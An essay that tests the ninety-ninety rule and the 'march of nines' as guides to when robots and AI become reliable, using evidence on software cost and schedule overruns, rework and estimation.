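# The ninety-ninety rule and software schedule overruns as a guide to when AI becomes reliable

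## What the ninety-ninety rule says and how roboticists use it

The ninety-ninety rule is a programmers' joke about schedules. Its best-known version comes from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90 percent of a program's code "accounts for the first 90 percent of the development time", and the remaining 10 percent "accounts for the other 90 percent of the development time". People who build robots and AI systems use the rule to argue that when a machine performs well in a demonstration, most of the work needed to make it dependable may still remain.

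Cargill's line appeared in September 1985 in Jon Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a collection of short pieces of advice that readers had sent to his column in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Bentley put it among the sayings on managing software and headed it "Rule of Credibility". That name did not stick, according to *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. Bentley told readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt, and he usually credited whoever had sent him a rule, whether or not that person had invented it. He also asked readers to restate a rule more precisely, look for cases where it helped or where ignoring it led to disaster, and work out which rules sometimes mislead. These exercises suit Cargill's rule because much depends on which restatement a speaker has in mind.

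### The arithmetic of the joke

The shares of code add up to 100 percent and the shares of time add up to 180 percent, which makes sense if "90 percent of the time" means 90 percent of the planned time. Suppose a manager plans a project for ten months. The programmers write the first 90 percent of the code in nine months, so the project looks on schedule until the tenth month. The plan allows one month for the last 10 percent, but it takes nine. The project ends after 18 months, so its overrun ratio (actual time divided by estimated time) is 1.8.

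The joke predates Cargill's version. Don Woods's *An Abridged Collection of Interdisciplinary Laws* (1979), a list of comic laws in the files of Stanford's AI laboratory, includes a "Ninety-ninety Rule of Project Schedules", with "task" where Cargill has "code". The list also includes a blunter law, under Golub's name, that a carelessly planned project takes three times as long as expected and a carefully planned one only twice as long.

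In the mid-1970s, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, complained in *The Mythical Man-Month* that coding is "90% finished" for half of the total coding time, the same proportion as Cargill's 90 parts out of 180. But Brooks was writing about progress reports, and his remedy was to replace vague milestones with ones so definite that a programmer could not deceive himself about having reached them. On his account, the 90 percent is someone's impression of how much of the work is done, and that impression may be wrong.

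The joke is also easy to mistake for a misprint. In June 2005 an anonymous editor of Wikipedia's article on the rule changed the first share of time from 90 percent to 10, so that the total came to 100. Other editors restored the original, according to the article's discussion page, *Talk:Ninety–ninety rule*. The altered version makes a different claim. It no longer implies that a project overruns its schedule, and it has the last tenth of the work take nine times as long as everything before it, whereas in Cargill's version the two take equally long. In 2018 a Waymo engineer put forward the altered version as a serious claim.

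### From code to robots

In 2018 Sacha Arnoud, then head of perception at Waymo, gave a guest lecture at MIT titled *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project, whose cars had completed ten demanding 100-mile test routes by 2010, but it began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat only in late 2017. Arnoud wanted the students to see how much work lies between a demo and something safe enough for the road. "When you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go," he told them, and then said that 90 percent of the technology takes only 10 percent of the time. He presented these as the same thought, but the first implies that the remaining work equals the work so far, and the second that it takes nine times as long.

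He then said that the technology's capabilities, the team, the sensors, the overall quality of the system and the testing practices all have to grow tenfold. The list mixes a project's inputs with its results, and it makes the gap look even larger. If ten engineers work for one year on the demo and a hundred work for the other nine years, the demo takes 10 engineer-years and the rest takes 900, which makes the demo about one percent of the job. Arnoud was speaking in round numbers and surely did not intend them to be multiplied this way. Chunka Mui, who tied the lecture to the ninety-ninety rule by name in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*, settled on ten times the initial effort.

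Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving development at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, measured progress by the failure rate instead of by shares of the work. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress as "a march of nines" in which "every single nine is a constant amount of work". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90 percent success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. A demo that works 90 percent of the time has only one nine. An electricity supply with three nines is out for almost nine hours a year, and one with four nines is out for less than an hour. Karpathy estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, which works out to roughly 20 to 30 months per nine.

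He said the gap between demo and product is large where failure has serious consequences, as in driving or in software that guards people's personal data, and that plenty of tasks may not be like that. Other people tend to leave out this condition when they repeat the phrase.

O'Reilly credits Karpathy with coining the term. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, gives it a longer history among silicon wafer makers seeking purity and web hosts seeking uptime. Kelly reports as "workplace folklore" that each nine takes the same amount of work, but he also reports that some technologists say each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the one before. He explains both versions by saying that a team cannot reach the next nine by doing more of what it already does. The team needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring or a different way of organizing the work, and people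 resist changing a system that seems to run well.

Kelly then switches from counting nines to Cargill's ratio, concluding that full autonomy may take as much effort as all the work so far on getting to today's Waymo. Equal work per nine implies this only if as many nines remain as have already been achieved. Under the tenfold version, the next nine alone would take about nine times all the effort to date.

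The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, measures progress in calendar time. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, he says a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to deliver 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine. He points out that graduate students help the robot through its task in the laboratory, but customers have no such help. Engineers then need years to find out when a method fails and to build defenses against each failure. His companion piece on AI, *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix, unless the builders limit how they deploy the system. He repeated the ten-year figure in a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*. Ten years per nine is four to six times slower than the rate Karpathy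 remembers from Tesla.

The idea that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work has since become common. In RobTalk's *90% of Robot Demos Never Make It to a Real Factory*, an engineer at the robot maker RobCo says that success rates of 80 to 90 percent are relatively easy to reach and that getting to 99 percent takes as much development again. He credits the idea to "a very famous researcher", presumably Karpathy. VentureBeat applies it to AI agents in business software. Karpathy and Rodney Brooks both speak from long experience, and the RobCo engineer has experience of his own, but the repetition adds little evidence because so many people are quoting the same interview.

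There is little dispute that some gap exists between demonstration and deployment. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an assessment of robot performance in 2026, warns that a task which looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo says that better AI alone will not close the gap, even after more than 15 years and 200 million driverless miles. The disagreement is over the gap's size, which differs between versions of the rule.

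### Three claims under one name

The overrun claim is that a project takes about twice its planned time. The last-tenth claim is that the final tenth of the work takes at least as long as the rest. The per-nine claim is that each tenfold cut in failures takes about as much work as the one before.

Cargill's joke contains both the overrun claim and the last-tenth claim, but either can be true without the other. An experienced manager who expects trouble at the end might plan ten months for the first nine-tenths of a project and ten for the last tenth, and finish on schedule. The last tenth takes as long as everything before it, but the project doesn't overrun. Another project might run at half the expected speed throughout. It would take twice its planned time, but its last tenth would take only a tenth of the total.

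The per-nine claim doesn't involve a plan or a point at which the work is finished. To see how much the versions differ, suppose a team has reached 90 percent after one year and wants to know how long the whole job will take.

| Version | What the first year bought | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Cargill | 90 percent of the code | 2 years |
| Arnoud, 90 percent in a tenth of the time | 90 percent of the technology | 10 years |
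| Karpathy, equal work per nine | 90 percent success | 2 years for 99 percent, 5 years for 99.999 percent |
| Tenfold work per nine, as The Technium reports it | 90 percent success | 11 years for 99 percent, 11,111 years for 99.999 percent |
| Rodney Brooks | A laboratory demonstration | At least 11 years for 99.9 percent, at least 31 for 99.999 percent |

The Karpathy row assumes that the team works at a steady rate, so equal work takes equal time. It matches Cargill's two years if the target is 99 percent, and Arnoud's ten years if the target is ten nines, or one failure in ten billion. The total therefore depends on the target, and people in the industry name quite different ones. Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026) puts the requirement for home robots at 99.999 percent, because a single mistake could mean a stove left on or a fall in the shower. Oliver Ortlieb, technology chief of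 Ultra Robotics, told a June 2026 panel that autonomy and hardware would take a long time to reach "even 99.9%", as Manufacturing Dive reports. Going from 99.9 to 99.999 percent adds two nines, which would take the imaginary team two more years under Karpathy's rule and twenty under Rodney Brooks's law.

A reliability target also needs a unit. Kelly puts human drivers at six nines per mile for injuries and eight for deaths. Per ten-mile trip, the same drivers would have five nines for injuries and seven for deaths.

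The table's middle column also mixes 90 percent of the code, 90 percent of the technology and 90 percent success, which are three different quantities. A program can be completely written and still fail one time in ten, or be half written with finished parts that almost never fail. If someone sees a robot succeed in nine trials out of ten and predicts that the last 10 percent will take as long as the first 90, they are mistaking a success rate for a share of the work.

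### Prediction or hindsight

Do these claims predict anything, or do they only explain delays afterwards? Some similar sayings could never be disproved by a missed deadline. For example, the Jargon File lists alongside Cargill's rule a law it attributes to the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, which says that the time from now until a project's completion tends to become constant.

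Cargill's and Arnoud's rules give a finish date only once someone has decided when the work was 90 percent done. Mui noticed that Arnoud never told his audience how far Waymo had got through its last stretch. Google's project began in 2009. If its test routes of 2010 marked the 90 percent point, the first tenth of the time took about a year, and Arnoud's ratio puts the finish around 2019. If the driverless rides of late 2017 marked it, the same ratio puts the finish close to 2100. Someone who chooses the 90 percent point after the product ships can make the rule fit almost any history.

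A less ambiguous method is what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar past cases, called the reference class, and setting aside the details of the current one. A builder taking the outside view would estimate how long a kitchen will take from how long the last twenty took, rather than by adding up the time for each step. The method is meant largely to counter the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work ran late.

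For AI reliability, the hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of similar cases to compare it with. Late software projects, self-driving cars and AI models' results on successive tests could each serve, but they may suggest different answers. The claim about overruns is the easiest to check against similar cases, because finished software projects often have records of both their estimated and actual costs.

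## How late and over budget finished software projects have been

If the overrun claim is right, records of finished software projects should show overrun ratios of about two. For years the most quoted figure was higher. It came from the Standish Group, an American research and consulting firm, which surveyed IT executives for its first CHAOS report in 1994 and announced an average cost overrun of 189 percent. That would mean projects cost 2.89 times their estimates. Government advisers and researchers repeated the number for a decade, and some people used it to excuse overruns. For example, the reviewers of one project that had cost about two and a half times its estimate judged the result not so bad because the industry average was worse.

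### The 189 percent figure

Jørgensen and Moløkken, who studied software estimation at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory, looked for a definition of Standish's 189 percent figure for cost overruns. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, they report finding only three conflicting informal descriptions. In the first, 189 percent is the average overrun of projects that Standish classes as "challenged", roughly those that finished late, over budget or without all their features. The second also includes cancelled projects, but doesn't explain how to measure the final cost of a project that was never finished. In the third, challenged projects cost an average of 189 percent *of* their estimates, which is an overrun of only 89 percent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of the results, the result was close to 89 percent.

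That would be a ratio of 1.89, close to the 1.8 in Cargill's joke. But the average leaves out the successful projects, 16 percent of the total, and Standish may have counted projects that came in under budget as exactly on budget. The sampling is a bigger problem, because Standish, by its own account, asked executives to "share failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had chosen its projects, the firm replied that telling them would be like giving its business away.

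Three peer-reviewed surveys published between 1984 and 1992 put the average cost overrun at 33 or 34 percent, and the two researchers could think of no reason why projects should have gone so much worse in 1994. Standish's average then fell to 142 percent in 1996, 69 percent in 1998 and 43 percent in 2002. It is much easier to believe that the first samples were unrepresentative than that the industry transformed itself within a few years. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, a wider literature review by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60 to 80 percent of projects overran their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30 to 40 percent.

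Standish also classifies projects by outcome, and ACM Queue gives its 2020 figures as 31 percent successful, 50 percent challenged and 19 percent failed. Dutch researchers Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef checked these categories against the records of 1,211 projects and concluded that the definitions are misleading. A project counts as successful only if it meets its original estimates, so an organization can improve its score by inflating its estimates.

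The average and median overrun can differ widely for the same set of projects. In its survey of earlier studies, *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that one organization's 867 projects went over budget by an average of 286 percent, while the median project came in 38 percent under budget. A few projects with very large overruns raised the average.

### An archive of 5,392 projects

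The same gap between average and median appears in a much larger set of records. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The researchers asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Some of the 29 were consultancies or software suppliers with many clients, so their data covers 2,739 projects at 872 firms. The other 2,653 projects come from 104 US government agencies, which must file cost estimates and actual spending for their IT investments. The researchers obtained those filings through freedom of information requests.

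Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 of the projects. The estimates came from the final business cases, which usually presented them as the most likely cost, with little added for contingencies. The mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, the same as in Cargill's joke, and the median was 1.0.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe overruns and underruns as about equally frequent. According to a footnote they added a year later in *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023), 1,870 projects (40 percent) cost more than estimated, and 495 of those (10.6 percent of all projects) cost more than double. Someone who applied the ninety-ninety rule to the cost of every project in the archive would have been too pessimistic about nearly nine in ten. The size of the overruns showed no statistically significant change over the 13 years, so the data give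 no sign that organizations were learning to estimate better.

### How a tenth of the projects produce the average

The mean and the median differ because the worst projects are so much worse than the rest. In a bell-shaped distribution, such as the heights of adults, extreme cases are too rare and too mild to move the average much. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that cost overruns above a ratio of 2.0 follow a power law, in which each doubling in size reduces the number of cases by the same proportion, so very large overruns are still fairly common.

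Their exponent of 2.3 describes how quickly the curve falls, and the chance of exceeding a given ratio falls with an exponent one lower, 1.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the chance of costing more than x times the estimate is therefore (x/2)^−1.3. About 12 percent of those projects would cost more than ten times their estimates.

| Actual cost exceeds the estimate by a factor of | Share of the projects that more than doubled | Share of all projects |
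|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 4 | 41 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 10 | 12 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 20 | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 100 | 0.6 percent | 0.07 percent |

The same curve gives an average ratio of 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7, for the projects that more than doubled. These are 10.6 percent of all projects, so they contribute about 0.9 to the overall mean of 1.8. The remaining nine-tenths contribute the other 0.9, so they average about 1.0. Most projects finished near their budgets, some well below, and a tenth went far enough over to pull the mean up to 1.8, so the archive's agreement with Cargill's arithmetic is something of a coincidence.

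This mean is also unstable. The worst project in the archive was a small job to customize a workflow, budgeted at $1,500, that ended up costing $425,000. It alone adds 0.06 to the mean of all 4,677 ratios. Above a ratio of ten, the real projects are even more extreme than the fitted curve. When the researchers fitted only the projects above a cut-off somewhere between about 7 and 19, they got exponents below 2, which means the power law has no finite average. They conclude that the average cost overrun of IT projects does not exist, in the sense that larger samples would keep producing larger averages. Their main fit, with an exponent of 2.3, does have a finite average. Under either fit, another sample of the same size could easily have a mean well away from 1.8.

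The proposed explanation for why a few projects go so badly is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so trouble in one component can force changes in many more. To test this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each. They gave one component a random overrun and passed the same overrun to everything that depended on it. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, but only above about 29 times the estimate, whereas the tail for real projects begins at two times. They had also let the first component overrun by as much as 280 times its cost. The simulation makes the explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence that real projects fail this way.

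*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports cost overruns from a newer archive compiled by Flyvbjerg's group. The mean cost ratio is 1.73 for 5,360 IT projects, compared with 1.01 for solar farms, 1.15 for roads, 1.75 for hydroelectric dams and 2.20 for nuclear power stations. IT projects and dams have almost the same average, but 18 percent of IT projects went more than 50 percent over budget, compared with 37 percent of dams. The IT projects that went that far over therefore probably had much larger overruns than the dams that did. The group's two IT archives are close in size and presumably share many projects, so their agreement is not much of an independent check.

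### Time overruns are smaller

Cargill's joke is about time, but nearly all of the evidence so far has been about money. Projects do tend to finish late, but most of the recorded late projects took less than twice as long as planned, and the most extreme schedule overruns are much smaller than the most extreme cost overruns.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. It describes the typical project as on budget and 24 percent late. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) used a sample of 1,471 projects and stressed that one in six was an extreme case, about 200 percent over budget and almost 70 percent late. *Double Whammy*, the working paper on a sample of the same size, reports that projects were 55 percent late on average. A study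 by the consultancy McKinsey and Oxford researchers covered more than 5,400 IT projects costing over $15 million each. On average, they ran 45 percent over budget and only 7 percent over time, according to *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025).

| Projects | Cost ratio | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector, projects near their budgets (median) | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Public sector, the most extreme 18 percent (median) | 2.3 | 1.41 |
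| 1,471 projects, all (mean) | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| 1,471 projects, the most extreme sixth (mean) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| More than 5,400 large projects (mean) | 1.45 | 1.07 |

None of these time ratios reaches 1.8, even for the projects that went far over budget. This may be partly because a manager who is falling behind can hire more people, which limits the delay but increases spending.

Of the 1,471 projects in the sample, 1,180 came from US federal forms, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg treated a federal project as finished once it had used at least 90 percent of its budget. If the ninety-ninety rule is right and the last tenth of a project takes as long as everything before it, many of these records stop just before the worst of the delay, unless the agencies' latest forecasts already included that delay. The true average could therefore be well above 55 percent.

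The 2022 archive includes schedules for 962 projects. The power law for schedules starts at a ratio of actual to planned time of 1.08 and has an exponent of 3.3, so the tail is thinner than for cost. By the same calculation as before, about a quarter of the projects that ran more than 8 percent late took over twice their planned time. Of those, 2.5 percent took more than ten times as long as planned, compared with 12 percent for cost.

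The curve also implies that projects more than 8 percent late took 1.9 times as long as planned on average, though half of them took less than about 1.5 times as long. This is the best support in the archive for the overrun claim, but it covers only projects that are already late, so the average for all 962 must be lower. A manager who has just learned that a project will miss its date could reasonably assume it will take twice as long as planned. That assumption is usually too pessimistic for a project that has just begun.

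Older surveys offer somewhat more support. Mark Keil and colleagues asked auditors about projects they had worked on, and the auditors classed 30 to 40 percent of them as "escalated", roughly what other people call runaway projects. Those finished 133 percent late on average, taking 2.33 times as long as planned, while the other 60 to 70 percent averaged 22 percent late. Budzier and Flyvbjerg, who summarize the survey, warn that people remember recent and dramatic projects better than ordinary ones.

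### Which projects the records leave out

All of these figures come from finished or nearly finished projects with records. The 2022 archive excludes cancelled projects because organizations rarely track what they would have cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect that including them would make the results worse. They are surely right, but the cancellation rate limits how much worse. Chris Sauer and colleagues found in a British survey that clients or managers had cancelled 9 percent of projects. If all of those would have cost more than double their estimates, the share of projects that did so would rise from 10.6 percent to about 19 percent. The 1994 CHAOS report put cancellations at 31 percent, which is probably too high given whom Standish asked. With that figure the share would be 38 percent, so the median project would still cost less than twice its estimate.

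Volunteering is another source of bias. Only 8 percent of the firms approached for the 2022 archive took part, and a firm that tracks its overruns and will reveal them probably manages projects better than most. The US agencies could not decline, so their data are a useful check on this bias. Public-sector projects, most of them from those agencies, had a mean ratio of 2.1, compared with 1.4 for private ones, though the public-sector median was still 1.0.

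Some of the underruns also reflect budget cuts rather than good estimating. In the public-sector study, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half the projects had their budgets cut, by an average of 75 percent. If an agency plans to spend $100 million, has its budget cut to $25 million and spends it all on a fraction of the system, the project's cost ratio is 0.25. It's unclear how common this is, because *Double Whammy*, by the same two researchers, reported that only 6 percent of projects came in more than 30 percent below budget. Still, a median cost ratio of 1.0 doesn't prove that the typical organization got everything it planned at the price it expected.

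The way clients choose projects pushes the figures in the opposite direction, through what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose several firms bid for a contract, their estimates are right on average, and the client picks a low one. Low estimates are more likely to be underestimates, so the chosen project will probably overrun, even though the bidders as a group were not optimistic.

Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* gives a formula for the expected overrun when a client picks a low bid. As a fraction of the average estimate, the overrun is (1 − ρs)(1 − w), where ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, s is the spread of actual efforts divided by the spread of estimates, and w is the winning estimate divided by the average one. In his example, the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual efforts (so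 s is 0.5), and the client takes a bid at half the average. The expected overrun is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent of the average estimate.

In this example, the bidders estimate 100 days on average, which is also the true average, and the winner bids 50. For each day an estimate falls below the average, the actual work is only 0.3 days shorter on average, so the winner should expect to need 85 days. That is 35 days over the bid, an overrun ratio of 1.7 (85 divided by 50). A client can therefore end up with a ratio close to Cargill's 1.8 just by choosing a low bid from an unbiased group of bidders.

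There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) combined a statistical model with an experiment in which software professionals estimated tasks and then completed them. He concluded that selection could explain much of the effort overrun. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this, though he acknowledges that it has other possible explanations. In his slides for the talk *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, Jørgensen goes further and says that in-house projects, where nobody picks a winning bid, have no effort overrun on average. That may be too simple, since managers inside a company also choose between proposals and have reason to favor the cheap ones. But if he is even roughly right, overrun ratios from contract work are a poor guide for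 estimates made without competitive bidding.

The archives cannot show whether the last tenth of the work causes the overruns, because a project's final cost or date does not show when its problems began. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on whether overruns arise early or late in a project.

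## What happens inside projects that are nearly done

Testing the claim about the last tenth requires records or models of projects under way. Managers call the relevant pattern the 90% syndrome. As Ford and Sterman define it in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003), a project with the syndrome reaches about 90 percent completion on schedule, then stalls, and finishes after about twice its planned time. A senior manager at one company they worked with said that products took 225 percent of the projected time on average, so he could predict a finish date "plus or minus a project".

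### Two chips that ran late

Ford and Sterman's main example is a custom computer chip they call Rattlesnake. The schedule allowed 34 weeks for a single pass from product definition through design, prototype and testing to production, with no time to go back and fix anything. The work went a little slowly but smoothly, and at the deadline the project was apparently 79 percent complete. But tests of the prototype turned up major problems, so the designers revised the chip. Tests of the second prototype turned up more, and they revised it again. The project finished in week 81, so the last 21 percent took 47 weeks, longer than everything before it.

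A second chip, Python, stayed close to its 39-week schedule through week 20 and was 73 percent complete at the deadline. Progress then slowed from 1.8 percent of the project per week to 0.9 percent, and the team finished in week 69.

Both projects slowed down badly, and Ford and Sterman count both as cases of the syndrome. But Python contradicts the claim that the last tenth of the work takes half the time. At its deadline, 27 percent of the work remained and more than half of its 69 weeks had already passed, so the last tenth can't have taken that long. At 0.9 percent a week, it took about 11 weeks, a sixth of the total. Rattlesnake fits the claim only if it got from 79 to 90 percent within about six weeks of its deadline and then almost stopped. That is possible, since it had been moving faster than that before.

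### How finished work becomes unfinished

Ford and Sterman attribute the stall to rework, which is work that a team counts as finished, later finds faulty and must do again. It begins when an inspector misses a fault in a completed task. The team counts the task as done and hands it on. The next team builds on it, so some of their work is wrong too, however careful they are. Much later, a test exposes the fault.

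Suppose the testers of a prototype chip find a short circuit between two layers. They have to trace it to the design and agree with the designers on what went wrong. Everyone then repeats work that had already counted towards completion. The designers correct and recheck the design, other engineers redo the layout and the masks used to print the circuit, the factory makes a new prototype, and the testers start again.

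Companies make this worse when they overlap the phases of a project to save time, because later teams build more before anyone tests the earlier work. Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project with different amounts of overlap. In the base case, rework added 55 percent to the project's nominal amount of work. With 50 percent more overlap, the project finished 22 percent sooner, but the uncorrected errors that reached the customer rose from 5 to 6.7 percent of the project's scope.

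Schedule pressure also weakens the inspections. One engineer admitted that his team had not analyzed how the first prototype might fail: "We just don't have time to do it." Some engineers hide the faults they find. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 1999), an earlier working paper with the same title, reports that engineers hope another team will have to reveal its errors first, because the resulting delay gives them time to fix theirs without admitting to them.

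The simulation closely reproduced Python's slowdown, even though every simulated team had as many people as it needed. This shows that rework can stall a project even when it has enough staff. It is weaker evidence that rework caused most of Python's delay, because the researchers set the model's parameters using their study of Python.

### An example with 100 tasks

Imagine a software project of 100 equal tasks. The team can do ten a week, so the manager plans for ten weeks. The team gets 40 percent of the tasks wrong, which matches the share of code that needed rework in large commercial programs, according to a study that the 1999 paper cites. The team discovers each mistake seven weeks after making it.

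A seven-week delay is long but realistic. Drawing on his consulting firm's simulations of dozens of large development projects, Cooper found in *The Rework Cycle* (1993) that teams typically discover faults after a quarter to three-quarters of the time scheduled for the original design work. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every repair succeeds and the team finishes the original tasks before starting repairs.

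| Week | Tasks done or redone | Faults found at week's end | Reported progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 30% | 18% |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 60% | 36% |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 70% | 42% |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 76% | 48% |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | 82% | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 88% | 60% |
| 11 | 10 | 4 | 94% | 70% |
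| 12 | 6 | 4 | 96% | 76% |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 96% | 80% |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 96% | 84% |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 96% | 92% |
| 17 | 4 | 4 | 96% | 96% |
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Reported progress counts every completed task except those with known faults, while true progress counts only the tasks done correctly. For seven weeks the reports match the plan exactly. At the deadline the manager believes the project is 88 percent done, but it is 60 percent done. Reported progress then stays at 96 percent from week 12 to week 17, because each week the team repairs four faulty tasks and learns of four more.

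The project takes 18 weeks, the same as in Cargill's joke, but only because the delay in finding faults is seven weeks. It would take 16 weeks with a five-week delay and 14 with a two-week delay. Fourteen is the minimum, since the 100 tasks and 40 repairs are 14 weeks of work. Half of the eight-week overrun therefore comes from the repairs and half from waiting for faults to appear. If the team also got 40 percent of its repairs wrong, the 140 pieces of work would become about 167 and the project would take even longer.

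The example supports the last-tenth claim more strongly when the manager looks at reported progress than at true progress. Reported progress passes 90 percent early in week 11, with more than seven weeks left, or about 43 percent of the project's total time. True progress passes 90 percent in the middle of week 16, and the last tenth takes two and a half weeks. Most of the work left when reported progress reaches 90 percent is earlier work that the team had wrongly counted as finished.

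Cooper saw something similar with his clients. He judged true progress after a project ended, by dividing the hours spent up to a given date by the total hours the project took. He writes that in typical conditions an honest manager might report 90 percent when 75 or 80 percent is done. (His method would give about 73 percent in the example.) Such a manager has 20 to 25 percent of the work left, which is at least twice as much as he thinks but well below the 50 percent that Cargill's rule requires.

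The gap can be much wider earlier on. One client had a thousand people on a project that seemed two-thirds to three-quarters complete. A year later it seemed no further along. Cooper explained that a team in those conditions can report 70 percent completion when the real figure is 30, and that after the "lost year" this team was still reporting about 70 percent when the real figure had reached 60. The team had made a lot of progress but had also found a lot of old faults. Cooper acknowledges that smoothly running projects rarely hire consultants, so his figures probably exaggerate how much rework an ordinary project needs.

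### How an estimate changes the project

A team can also wrongly report that it is 90 percent done because the job is bigger than anyone thought. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and concluded that the syndrome comes from a combination of underestimating the project and measuring its progress imprecisely, since managers can't see how much of the software is finished.

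*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) describes one such project, the software for controlling NASA's DE-A satellite. NASA expected 16,000 lines of code and ended up with 24,400. At 14,400 lines, the program would have looked 90 percent written when measured against the plan, but it was only 59 percent of its final length.

Abdel-Hamid found that managers, especially early in a project, tend to measure progress by how much of the budget they have used. A programmer who has spent 45 of 50 budgeted days reports that the work is 90 percent done. Under this method, every project appears to be on schedule until its time nearly runs out, and the 90 percent in Cargill's joke measures only the budget used.

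DE-A showed the syndrome clearly. Its estimated completion rose as planned to between 80 and 90 percent, then rose slowly. The work took 2,200 person-days, twice the estimate, but only 380 working days against a planned 320. NASA had to freeze the software 90 days before the satellite's launch, so the managers hired heavily as the deadline approached, and most of the overrun became extra cost rather than delay.

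Ford and Sterman objected in a 1999 paper that underestimated size can't explain stalls in projects whose scope is clear and stable from the start. That seems right, and their rework mechanism explains those stalls. A project can easily suffer from both underestimated size and rework.

Abdel-Hamid's 1990 paper is mainly about a different problem: the estimate itself changes how a project goes. He compared two methods of estimating DE-A from its true size. COCOMO, a standard formula, gave 1,305 person-days, and a hypothetical tool called WHIZ gave 3,500. Both put the duration at 237 days. COCOMO's estimate was closer to the 2,200 person-days NASA actually used, with an error of 41 percent against 59 percent for WHIZ. But NASA's managers would have hired different numbers of people at different times if they had started from either estimate, so Abdel-Hamid ran the simulated project again from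 each.

| Starting estimate | Estimated person-days | Final person-days | Estimated working days | Final working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's own (what happened) | 1,100 | 2,200 | 320 | 380 |
| COCOMO (simulated) | 1,305 | 2,588 | 237 | 316 |
| WHIZ (simulated) | 3,500 | 3,516 | 237 | 243 |

WHIZ now has a cost overrun ratio of 1.0, while the other two have ratios of about 2.0. It looks almost perfect because its budget is so generous, but the project costs 60 percent more than the real one did.

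In a second experiment, Abdel-Hamid gave the simulated managers the correct project size from the start and tried a range of budgets. The project took the least effort with a budget of about 1,900 person-days, which saved 234 person-days compared with the historical figure of 2,200. A manager who used DE-A's actual effort to plan an identical project would therefore repeat the waste caused by NASA's original mistake. These results come from one model fitted to one project, and the conclusion partly follows from the model's assumption that people fill spare time with extra features and coffee breaks. That assumption is reasonable, though, and it complicates the use of past projects as a reference class. If managers responded to the ninety-ninety rule by doubling their budgets, overrun ratios might fall towards 1.0 while the projects became more expensive.

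### Do estimates improve towards the end?

Many managers expect their estimates to become steadily more accurate as a project goes on. The usual picture of this is the "cone of uncertainty", which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. An estimate made at the start might be four times too high or too low, and the range narrows to nothing by the end. According to Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*, Boehm said in a footnote that he had set the ranges "subjectively". Later writers took his drawing for a summary of data and cited one another as support.

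Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, collected data on projects at his employer, the software company Landmark Graphics, and the data didn't fit the usual reading of the cone. The ratios of actual to estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, so a ratio twice the typical one is as likely as a ratio half of it. The range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the project.

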